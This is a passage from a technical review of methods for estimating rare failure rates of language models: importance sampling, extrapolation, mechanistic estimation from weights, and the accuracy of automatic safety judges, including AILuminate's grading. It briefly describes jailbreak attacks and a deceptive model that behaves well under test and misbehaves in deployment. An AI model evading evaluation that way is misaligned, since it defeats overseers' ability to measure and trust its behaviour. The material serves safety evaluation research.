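ALE also chooses α* without judging any answers. It draws 128 answers at each of several values of α and measures how much their probabilities differ from those under the earlier model. It uses these differences to infer the range of α where the failure rate probably rises in a straight line, and draws the batch to be judged near the end of that range.

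Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts that each contained at least five failures. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, for failure rates down to about one in 100,000. Twenty-nine estimates were for single expressions, and the other 12 were for complete functions from a public coding benchmark. Two of the function estimates were outside that range, one about eight times too low and the other five times too high.

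The same batch of answers can also be used for importance sampling, so the two methods can be compared directly. For one function, none of the failing programs found by direct counting appeared in the altered model's batch. Importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, while the straight line was 31% too high. When the batch contained at least 90% of the target's failures, importance sampling was within 40% of the direct count and was usually more accurate than the line. A tester can't tell which case applies without the direct count that the method is supposed to replace.

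ALE mainly reduces the number of answers that people must judge. On the single expressions, it needed about a quarter as many judged answers as importance sampling with a separately tuned proposal, but it generated nearly as many answers in total. This would still help the coding assistant's developer, whose two reviewers could judge 1,024 answers in about 170 hours of combined work, whereas three million would take them 500,000 hours. However, the result would apply only to the prompt they tested. The experiments kept the prompt fixed, although ALE's formulas allow it to vary.

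### How the methods compare

The number of judged rollouts in this table is for one estimate. Programs did the judging in all of these tests.

| Method | Access needed | Judged rollouts | Rarest rate checked | Model size (parameters) | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposals (Angell and colleagues) | Weights and examples of the failure | 500 to 1,000, plus a shared pilot | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 8 billion, plus Phi-4 | Can miss kinds of failure that steering rarely produces |
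| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights and a training signal | 38,400 in training, then 128 or more | About 1 in a billion, for single tokens | 120 million and 2.6 billion | Larger errors for combined events and poorly matched signals |
| Markov chains (McAllister Dorman and colleagues) | Control over partial answers and a score | 128,000 in the rival's test | About 1 in 90,000, in the rival's test | 120 million | Found nothing at 1 in 560,000 or below |
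| Logit-path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token probabilities of the model and a less safe version | Up to about 2,200 | 1 in 100,000, for ranking prompts | 4 billion | The line may bend; accuracy of the rates not reported |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | 1,024, plus an unjudged scan | About 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion | Errors of five and eight times on two functions |

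Steered proposals and Iterative Unalignment give unbiased estimates if the altered model can produce every failing answer. The Markov-chain estimate approaches the true rate as the chains get longer, but a short run can be far off. Logit-path extrapolation and ALE assume that an observed straight line continues, so drawing more answers doesn't correct them if the line bends. In the tests of complete functions, the biased method still avoided the largest errors.

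None of the five methods gives a buyer an upper confidence bound that holds whatever the failures look like. For a fixed prompt, a developer could use the bound by Dietrich and colleagues, because the exact probabilities it requires are available. Under the proposal, each answer would have to come entirely from either the altered or the original model. At a failure rate of one in a million, the bound would still require more runs than plain sampling.

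All the methods need more access than a chatbot's ordinary customers have. A customer who can only send prompts and read the answers would have to rely on plain sampling or on tests run by the developer.

### From short answers to agent tasks

The rarest verified events come from continuations of 10 to 50 tokens, and ALE's events come from short pieces of code. Angell and colleagues tested longer answers, but only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include every token of the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the final answer. For an agent, it has to include everything the model writes over the whole task. Responses from other software add no ratios to the weight if they are generated by the same rules in the test and in real use.

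Importance sampling would be difficult on an agent task of 50,000 tokens if the method altered the model at every token. If the probability ratios varied independently, they could vary by only about 0.4% per token before uneven weights more than doubled the number of answers needed. A method could avoid this by altering the model at only a few decisions, as Feng and colleagues did with dangerous maneuvers in traffic. It would first have to find the decisions that matter, such as when a coding agent chooses how to store a password. Extrapolation estimates the rate without multiplying these ratios, but nobody in these studies checked whether the straight line still fits for tasks of that length.

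## How can rare failure-causing inputs be counted, by search or from the model's weights?

A developer who has measured the failure rate for one prompt still doesn't know how common dangerous prompts are. To count them, the developer can search for inputs that cause failures, or run the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from its internal computations. The most ambitious proposal is to calculate the failure rate from the model's weights without running the model.

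### A test problem with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a version of the problem that is small enough to check. Their models always output the most likely next token, so only the input is random. A "failure" occurs when the model outputs a chosen target token. So q(x) is either 0 or 1, and the failure rate is the total probability of the inputs where q(x) = 1.

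An explicit formula gives the probability of every input. Each input has 21 to 34 independently chosen tokens. The eight input distributions include random hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and English words in random order.

Wu and Hilton ran transformers (the usual architecture for language models) with one, two and four layers on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution, and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. They picked up to 256 target tokens per model and distribution, with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,000 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would miss a one-in-10-million target more than 99% of the time.

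### Searching for inputs that fail

Their simpler search method is a form of importance sampling that adjusts each position in the input separately. For every token u that could stand at position i, it estimates how much u would raise the target's logit, using the model's gradient (the slope of the logit as the input changes). The proposal makes helpful tokens more common:

G_i(u) ∝ D_i(u) · exp(s_i(u)/T)

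Here D_i(u) is the original probability of token u at position i, s_i(u) is its estimated effect, and T sets how strongly the proposal favors tokens with higher estimated effects. A token's effect depends on the other tokens in the input, which are drawn from the proposal, so the method has to improve the effect estimates and the proposal together. It draws 256 inputs, updates the effect estimates, and repeats this 256 times. Each batch gives a weighted estimate of the failure rate, and the final estimate is the average across batches.

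This method fails when tokens matter only in combination. Suppose the target comes out on top only if the last two tokens are the same. Making any one token more common at either position then does little good. The second search method therefore scores the whole input by the target's logit M(x):

G(x) ∝ D(x) · exp(M(x)/T)

Nobody can list all possible inputs to turn this into exact probabilities, so the method takes a random walk instead. At each step it chooses a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. It runs 32 walks in parallel, discards the first 1,024 steps of each and reweights the inputs from the next 2,048.

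Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for prompts that defeat a model's safety training. They point out that any such attack can become an importance-sampling method if the tester can compute the importance weights. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how well the attack finds failing inputs, and if it finds none, the estimated failure rate is zero.

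### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

Quadratic Logit Decomposition doesn't have to find a failing input. It works with the activation vector, a list of 512 numbers that the model computes just before it assigns logits to the tokens. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and save the n vectors.
2. Rescale the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
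3. Find the shortest rescaled vector that would put the target on top. Its direction is the most plausible route to a failure.
4. Split each saved vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations that put the target on top.

With n at about 65,000, step 5 covers 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The computer can count the failures without trying each vector, because for each b the values of a that produce a failure form a single interval. After sorting the a's, it can almost immediately count how many lie in each interval.

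The benefit of recombining depends on how evenly a and b contribute to the failure. If they contribute equally, detecting a one-in-a-billion event takes about √(10⁹), or 32,000, runs. If only a matters, recombining doesn't help and detection takes a billion runs.

The method also assumes that a and b are independent, but step 2 guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton used many more runs, the method's estimates improved for a while and then plateaued, still worse than those from searching. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption, because more runs would have fixed an uneven split.

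The table converts their average squared errors into a typical factor by which an estimate missed the true rate.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the gap between logits | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Search, one position at a time | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Search by random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

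Both search methods beat extrapolation on average. The random walk did best on the largest model, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Its lead varied with the input distribution. On four-layer models, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.7 for prompts that follow a simple pattern, compared with 8.5 for the position-by-position search, but it did worse on Spanish text.

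These errors are large, since guessing the same rate for every token is only about 2.6 times worse than the best method on four layers. They are also somewhat lower than a tester of a real product would get. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates of other tokens, which the tester wouldn't have.

They still consider extrapolation worth developing, because search can be hopeless in principle. For example, a model might compute the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that nobody knows how to reverse. No search would find an input that produces a given code, but treating the output as random gives the probability that an input produces it, about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

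Wu and Hilton suggest moving beyond inputs with independent tokens by generating inputs with a second model, whose probabilities a tester can compute. For the coding assistant, this would measure the failure rate on the second model's requests, which may differ from customers' requests. Wu and Hilton also suggest formally defining "writes buggy code" by having another language model judge whether the code is buggy. Their experiments covered only single-token outputs.

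### Splitting inside the model

In this problem, multilevel splitting has a natural score, the target's logit minus the highest other logit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses this score to split activation vectors rather than inputs. The random steps of splitting are much easier with vectors because a vector can move by any small amount, whereas text can change only by whole tokens.

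The method first fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the rescaled coordinates of ordinary activation vectors, then applies splitting to vectors drawn from it. The gradient of the fitted distribution guides the small random steps in splitting toward typical vectors.

The result is an estimate of the failure rate under the fitted distribution, which only approximates the real one. The fit treats the coordinates as independent, much as Quadratic Logit Decomposition treats its two parts. The program can also reach vectors that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu trace some of their worst underestimates on hexadecimal strings to a poor fit in the tails.

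On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic Logit Decomposition mostly overestimated the rates, especially for rarer tokens. The splitting estimates were centered closer to the true rates but varied more from token to token.

Which method is better therefore depends on how much each kind of error matters. When Parulekar and Liu scored over- and underestimates about equally, splitting scored better on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition scored better. A buyer who fears hidden failures might prefer it too, but its estimates are usually too high rather than always, so they don't provide an upper bound. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certification.

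Even the reference rates are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token that appears once in a billion runs on average would appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a relative standard error of about 48%.

### A population with a few attackers

Some users look for failures on purpose. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, model a population in which a share η of users are attackers and ordinary users cause almost no failures:

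p ≈ η · P(harmful answer | attack)

The attackers use PAIR, an automated method in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model complies. It succeeded in 5% to 25% of attempts, depending on the turn. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the failure rate is 50 to 250 per million.

SCARCE estimates such rates by splitting. The score comes from the internal activations of the judge, Llama Guard, when it reads an answer. A high score doesn't always mean a harmful answer, so Wang and colleagues correct the result with labeled examples:

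P(harmful) = P(high score) · precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that score high. If precision is 80% and recall is 50%, the tester estimates the rate of harmful answers by multiplying the rate of high scores by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

For attacker shares (η) of one in 1,000 or more, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. More importantly, the reference rates were measured attack success rates multiplied by η, and they were low only because of that multiplication. Without SCARCE, one can measure a 10% success rate to within 10% using about 900 attacks, then multiply it by one in 1,000. The experiment shows that SCARCE can reproduce such a product, but not that it can find failures too rare to sample.

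The estimate also depends on the assumption that ordinary requests never lead to harmful answers. If 10% of attacks succeed and one user in 1,000 is an attacker, a harmful answer to one ordinary request in 10,000 would double the total failure rate. Most people who receive an insecure password check from the coding assistant probably never attacked it, so this model would miss most of the assistant's failures. The correction also has to match the style of attack. On a different style, the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.93% after Wang and colleagues refitted it.

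SCARCE's guarantee limits only overestimates. If the estimate at each level isn't too high on average, the final estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true rate. The guarantee therefore supports only a lower bound on the failure rate, as an unbiased estimate does.

### Forecasting the worst of many requests

A developer may also want to predict the highest failure probability among millions of future requests. Parulekar and Liu describe a method for this by Jones and colleagues (2025). The method measures the failure probability q(x) of each request in a small sample by drawing many answers. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the highest q(x) grows as more requests arrive.

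Any such forecast needs an assumption about the tail, the few requests with the highest failure probabilities. A simple version works with −ln q, which is large for safe requests and falls to zero as failure becomes certain. Suppose that the share of requests for which −ln q is below z is proportional to z^a, for some constant a. The worst of n requests lies roughly where this share equals 1/n. If q_m is the failure probability of the worst of m requests, then for n requests

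−ln q_n = (−ln q_m) · (m/n)^(1/a)

For example, suppose the assistant fails once in a million answers on the worst of 100 requests, and once in 100,000 on the worst of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then divides −ln q by 1.2. On the worst of a million requests, the assistant should fail about once in 780 answers.

This forecast goes beyond any failure rate in the sample, whereas the forecasts that Angell and colleagues made from reworded requests covered only failure rates that some measured request had already reached. It therefore relies on the tail continuing in the same way beyond the sample. If one request in 100,000 contains a template that makes the assistant fail every time, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including such a request. A million requests would include about ten of them, so the true worst-case failure rate would be 100% rather than one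 in 780.

A forecast of the worst case also differs from the failure rate in a purchase contract, which is an average over all requests. The forecast is most useful when one dangerous wording could spread to many users.

### Why analyze the weights?

All the methods so far run the model and observe its outputs or activations. A model that recognizes a test could behave well on every run and misbehave only in real use, but its weights are the same in both situations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, therefore wants to estimate failure rates from the weights, an approach it calls mechanistic estimation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* argues that good mechanistic estimates should expose a deceptive model during training, even if it behaves well on every training input.

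An estimate from the weights still depends on the input distribution. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt mentions a date in 2028, and the distribution contains no such prompts, a correct estimate of its failure rate is zero. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, however small, and a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could meet it by accident. The resulting failure rates might be far too low to measure by sampling.

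ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by plain sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but a few million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

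Checking this independence by sampling would save no trials, as with a pair of safeguards. ARC hopes to establish it from the weights instead, though it doesn't expect people to understand the analysis. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, as long as a program can use it to compute an estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It concerns a network M with weights θ, whose input has two parts, a context c and a random part x. The principle states that each architecture has an estimator G that works for every setting of the weights, provided it receives a suitable explanation π. The explanation may be at most proportional in length to the weights. For every tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three requirements:

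- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error, averaged over contexts, is no larger than that of plain sampling with 1/ε² runs.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

The second requirement is

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

where E and Var stand for the average and the variance over the variable in the subscript. The context is there to prevent cheating. Without it, the explanation could simply contain the right answer.

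ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but illustrates the idea with a network that has n-bit inputs. Suppose a rough analysis of the weights suggests an average output of zero, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it adjusts for only those 100 inputs unless the network's structure gives a reason to expect the same output on the others. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC believes that there is a short explanation, which the estimator would need to reach an estimate of 1.

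The argument for the principle is that large deviations have causes. Suppose a simple analysis estimates a circuit's average output as 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Two parts of the circuit might be correlated because they use the same inputs, and the explanation can include this fact. Or the output might depend only on the first ten bits of the input and happen to be 1 in 49% of the 1,024 cases. The explanation can then specify those ten bits, and the estimator can check each case.

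Proving the principle wouldn't by itself make low failure rates easier to certify. If the failure rate is one in a million and the estimator has as much time as a million runs take, the permitted error is about one in a million, or 100% of the rate, which is the same as plain sampling achieves. ARC expects, as a further conjecture, that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better on trained ones, because they have so much structure to exploit.

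The principle also doesn't require that anyone can find the explanation. In a second version, a program builds the explanation while the network trains, using computation proportional to that used for training. A buyer who received only the finished weights might not be able to reconstruct it.

### What has worked on random networks

The clearest demonstration so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026). (The first author is Wilson Wu; Gabriel Wu wrote the earlier paper with Hilton.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs. The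 weights in these experiments are random and untrained.

The average output of a single unit is easy to compute if its weighted sum follows a standard normal distribution. After ReLU, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Deeper in the network, the sums are no longer exactly normal and the units are correlated. The method tracks both effects with cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. All higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal.

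The program starts with the cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer. It calculates the effect of the weights directly but approximates the effect of ReLU with a series. It mostly ignores cumulants above a chosen order K, because there would otherwise be far too many. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes such methods as alternating between "deduction" steps, which carry out part of the computation exactly, and "projection" steps, which simplify the result. The cumulants at the last layer include the program's estimate of the average, obtained without running the network on any input.

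Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a given small error faster than plain sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU, though the experiments used both. With 256 units per layer and equal computation, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than plain sampling's for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. Spreading the sampled inputs more evenly improved sampling by a factor of only one to ten.

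The results on rare events are more relevant to failure rates. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, which turned the average output into a probability. Their method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs. Plain sampling would need about six million runs to reach that accuracy. The method outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities of around two in 100 million.

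The advantage shrinks as the network gets deeper. At each layer the method discards some information, and the next layer works with the resulting errors. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, relative to the variance of the output, the squared error is at most

c_K · (L/n)^K

where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and c_K depends only on K. Going from two to eight hidden layers at the same width would multiply this limit by 64 for K = 3 and by 256 for K = 4. The error of plain sampling, measured the same way, is 1/N for N runs at any depth. In the experiments with eight hidden layers, the method became worse than sampling at K = 4. A wider network would restore the advantage, but nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width. This is now also the subject of a public contest.

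### How far is this from a trained language model?

A network with four hidden layers of 256 units has about 330,000 weights, while many small language models have several billion. A language model also has attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and it writes its answer one token at a time. To estimate how often the coding assistant writes an insecure password check, the method would have to follow a probability distribution through hundreds of such steps and then through the judge. Wu and colleagues also list as an open problem how to handle input distributions known only from samples, such as the distribution of customers' requests.

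Training is an even bigger obstacle than size. In a random network, the ignored cumulants are small because the weights have no learned structure. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and ARC acknowledges that the ones its algorithm should track would have to be specified. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the much harder inductive step not yet done. That step would be a rule for updating the explanation after each small change to the weights during training.

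There are also reasons to doubt that the research program can succeed. ARC's conjecture implies that an algorithm could work out how often one chess-playing network beats another from the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play. Wu and colleagues themselves call the conjecture bold. It is also unclear what result would refute the conjecture, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition.

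Sampling has the advantage that its error bounds hold for any network. The proven error of the cumulant method is an average over random weights, so the error may be much larger for some networks. A deceptive model would be far from a random network, so its developer couldn't rely on that average. Wu and colleagues expect that handling networks chosen by an adversary would require access to the process that selected the weights.

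The evidence from trained models is also discouraging so far. In Wu and Hilton's experiments on small transformers, searching for failing inputs gave better estimates than extrapolating from activations. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, one of the extrapolation methods, still uses sampled runs, so the experiments did not test a fully mechanistic method. They do show how easily an assumption of independence can fail in a trained network.

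Even if a method worked, a buyer would need evidence that its estimates were accurate. The natural check is to compare them with direct counts, which took 4.3 billion runs per input distribution on models with at most four layers. For a large language model, direct counts would be practical only at much higher failure rates, and a method that is accurate at those rates could still miss a rarer kind of failure.

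## How accurate must the judge of failures be?

Like plain sampling, rare-event methods only estimate how often a judge would call an output a failure. When failures are common, a few wrong verdicts make little difference, but when failures occur once in a million outputs, wrong verdicts can outnumber them. Suppose an automatic judge examines the coding assistant's password checks and wrongly flags one secure answer in 1,000. In three million trials, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms, while an assistant that fails once in a million requests would produce about three insecure answers.

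### Correcting for known error rates

A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it flags an answer that really fails. Its specificity is the probability that it passes an answer that is really fine, so its false alarm rate is one minus the specificity. If p is the true failure rate, the judge on average flags this share of answers:

flagged rate = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)

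Solving for p gives

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The numerator subtracts the expected false alarms, and the denominator adjusts for both false alarms and missed failures. If the judge performs at chance, the denominator is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

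The formula works well for common failures. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 20% of answers, the true failure rate is 17.6%. If the specificity were 94%, the true rate would be 16.7%, which is nearly the same.

When the true failure rate is one in a million, a much smaller error in the measured specificity ruins the estimate. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, the judge flags about 0.10009% of the assistant's answers, and the formula correctly returns one in a million. But if the developer measures the specificity as 99.901%, the formula returns 12 in a million, and at 99.899% it returns minus 10 in a million.

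Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate, from which one can work out how precisely the specificity must be known. With m labeled secure answers, the specificity contributes a standard error of

√[specificity · (1 − specificity) / m] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To reduce this to one in a million, people would have to label about 1.2 billion secure answers. Even if the specificity were known exactly, a test of three million trials couldn't detect three real failures, because the number of false alarms varies by about 55 from one test to the next.

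### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates in the test as on the labeled answers. This assumption fails for the jailbreak benchmark of MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) checked their automatic evaluator against 859 responses labeled by people. The evaluator missed 16.4% of the violating responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

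In the benchmark itself, the evaluator flagged 11.08% of responses to plain harmful requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. The formula converts these figures to failure rates of −59% and −42%. An evaluator that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe responses can't flag only 11% of all responses, so its error rates must have been different in the benchmark, possibly because the labeled responses came from jailbreaks, while plain requests often lead to simple refusals that are easy to judge. Maple and colleagues caution that evaluator error may vary with the attack, the hazard and the system, and that the absolute rates are not precise.

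A developer who measures the judge's error rates on one version of the assistant and reuses them for the next assumes that the rates have not changed. But a retrained model may write insecure code in a style that the judge misses more often.

### Reviewing every flagged answer

False alarms take reviewers' time, but they don't have to distort the result, because people can review every flagged answer. At ten minutes per answer, reviewing 3,000 flagged answers takes 500 hours, while reviewing all three million would take 500,000. Only confirmed failures then count, so the judge's specificity no longer affects the calculation.

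Reviewing also lets the developer make the judge stricter. If the judge flags one answer in 100, the review takes 5,000 hours, but the judge will probably miss fewer insecure answers.

Missed failures are harder to deal with. If the judge catches a share s of all failures, the rate of confirmed failures is s · p, and a failure-free test needs 3/(s · p) trials instead of 3/p. The test grows from 3 million to 3.3 million trials if the judge misses 10% of failures, and to 6 million if it misses half. Both are feasible, but the developer has to know s.

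Sampling the answers that the judge passed is a poor way to find out how often it misses failures. If reviewers read 10,000 of them and find nothing wrong, as many as three in 10,000 could still be insecure, which is 300 times the rate the developer wants to claim. He has to test the judge on labeled failures, as he would a second safeguard. If he splits the 5% risk of error equally between the two measurements, the judge must catch 36 out of 36 failures to show that s is at least 90%, and the assistant must then pass 4.1 million trials without a confirmed failure.

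The assistant would need about 36 million trials to produce 36 failures. Reviewers would have to find those failures without the judge's help, because any set the judge found would exclude the ones it misses.

### Are failures from an altered model a fair substitute?

The altered models used for importance sampling produce plenty of failures. The importance weights can even correct for how often each failure would occur in the original model:

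s ≈ (total weight of the failures the judge caught) / (total weight of all failures)

People have to label all of the altered model's answers for this, including those that the judge passed.

The estimate is fair only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. A model pushed to ignore its training might store passwords in plain text, while the original's rare failures might be subtle mistakes in otherwise careful code. The judge would then seem more sensitive than it is, as it would with defects planted by hand.

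The choice of altered model can make this worse. Angell and colleagues, for example, tune their steering toward answers that the judge calls harmful. Harmful answers that the judge never flags don't influence the tuning, so the altered model may produce few of them. Someone measuring the judge should therefore choose the altered model using human labels or a different judge.

A developer could also measure the judge's sensitivity at several strengths of alteration. If it falls as the altered model gets closer to the original, the judge's sensitivity on the original model's failures is probably lower still. A judge that misses many of the altered model's failures is clearly unreliable, but one that catches them all may still miss the original model's failures.

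### Model judges, human panels and exact checkers

Model judges make far more errors on safety tasks than the one false alarm in 1,000 assumed above. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses to jailbreaks. The most accurate judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. The share of failures that JADES missed can be calculated from its reported accuracy, false alarm rate and F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses).

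| Judge and test set | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Failures missed | False alarms in 3 million safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons jailbreak evaluator, 859 responses | 37.9% | 16.4% | 1.1 million |
| JADES, 400 responses | 5.8% | about 9.5% | 174,000 |
| JADES, 330 responses without refusals | 3.9% | about 8% | 117,000 |

The last column is pessimistic, because responses to jailbreaks are unusually hard to judge. The coding assistant's ordinary answers should cause fewer false alarms. But tests of this size couldn't establish the accuracy the developer needs. The set of 330 contains 257 safe responses, and even a judge that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false alarm rate of 1.2%. Mu, an independent researcher, also used responses from older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each of the two sets comes from a paper that introduced one of the judges.

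Model judges can be similarly error-prone outside safety. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs drawn from different scientific reviews were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The correction formula is useful there if similar pairs are common, but with only 94 dissimilar pairs, the false alarm rate could be from about 0.7% to 9%.

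People disagree too. Nine reviewers independently labeled 40 responses for Maple and colleagues, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reliability was lower on the two questions behind the verdict: only 0.54 on whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and 0.63 on whether it helps someone carry it out. A single person labeled the remaining 819 responses.

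*Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 36,400 safety ratings of AI-generated conversations and found detection rates of 39.1% for Asian raters and 28.7% for White raters. In its simulations, diverse panels of eight to ten people reached a reliability of at least 70%, compared with 62% for smaller and more uniform panels. A panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but a claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate also needs a definition of failure that leaves little room for opinion.

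Exact checkers avoid most of this disagreement by applying a fixed rule. A parser checks whether a program follows the grammar of its language, and makes errors only if it has a bug. A proof checker confirms that each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones, so it can establish that a program meets a formal specification. It also rejects correct programs that lack a valid proof. Counting every rejection as a failure therefore overstates the failure rate, which is safer for a buyer than understating it. A collision sensor can misfire, but people can check its few alarms against video.

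However, exact checkers detect a narrower range of failures. A parser accepts insecure code if the grammar is correct, a proof covers only the properties in the specification, and a collision sensor doesn't register a near miss. For the coding assistant, a program could run each password check, create an account and search the database for the password in readable form. This would support a claim only about that defect, such as that fewer than one in a million answers store a readable password.

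### What AILuminate's top grade establishes

AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark for chatbots, gives its top grade to those with a low measured failure rate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate and privacy violations. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category. MLCommons keeps these prompts secret so that developers can't train on them, and provides a separate practice set of the same size.

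The evaluator combines the verdicts of several language models. Its makeup is secret because a developer who knew it could use the evaluator as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system. Ghosh and colleagues designed it to miss few violations, accepting a high false alarm rate. They observed that its errors were the largest source of uncertainty in the scores.

A system is graded "Excellent" if the evaluator flags at most 0.1% of its responses, or 12 of 12,000. The other four grades compare its flagged rate with that of a reference system, chosen from the safest small open models. The 0.1% threshold applies to the observed share, without a confidence bound. A system with a true flagged rate of exactly 0.1% would be graded "Excellent" about 58% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.15% about 9% of the time.

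Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require six or fewer flagged responses. If the rate were exactly 0.1%, 12 would be expected, and six or fewer would occur by chance 4.6% of the time, seven or fewer 9% of the time. This calculation assumes that the evaluator misses no violations and that the 12,000 prompts are independent, although MLCommons allowed its suppliers to write some of them as variants of others. If the evaluator missed 16.4% of violations, as the jailbreak evaluator did, the limit would fall from six to four.

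False alarms instead make a system look less safe than it is. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe responses, a flawless system would have 24 flags on average and less than a 1% chance of being graded "Excellent". Using more prompts reduces random variation, but false alarms grow in proportion to the number of prompts. MLCommons's argument that the large number of prompts limits the impact of false judgments therefore holds only for random variation.

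Ghosh and colleagues expect the comparison with the reference system to offset much of the bias in the other grades, since the evaluator also flags safe responses from the reference, but some bias remains. Suppose a system violates the standard in 0.5% of responses and the reference in 2%, a ratio of 0.25, which would be "Very Good". If the evaluator also flags 3% of safe responses, the measured rates are about 3.5% and 4.9%, and the ratio rises to 0.71, which is only "Good".

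Human review would remove most false alarms near the top grade, where reviewers would have only about a dozen flagged items to read. People already check a sample of the evaluator's verdicts, but MLCommons doesn't release the flagged items from the official test, so developers can't examine them themselves.

AILuminate also grades each hazard category by the same thresholds, using the 1,000 prompts in that category. One flagged response is compatible with "Excellent", even though the 95% upper bound on the rate is then 0.47%. With no flagged responses the bound is still 0.3%, so 1,000 prompts are too few to establish with 95% confidence that a category's rate is below 0.1%.

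## What is left of the claim when real use differs from the test?

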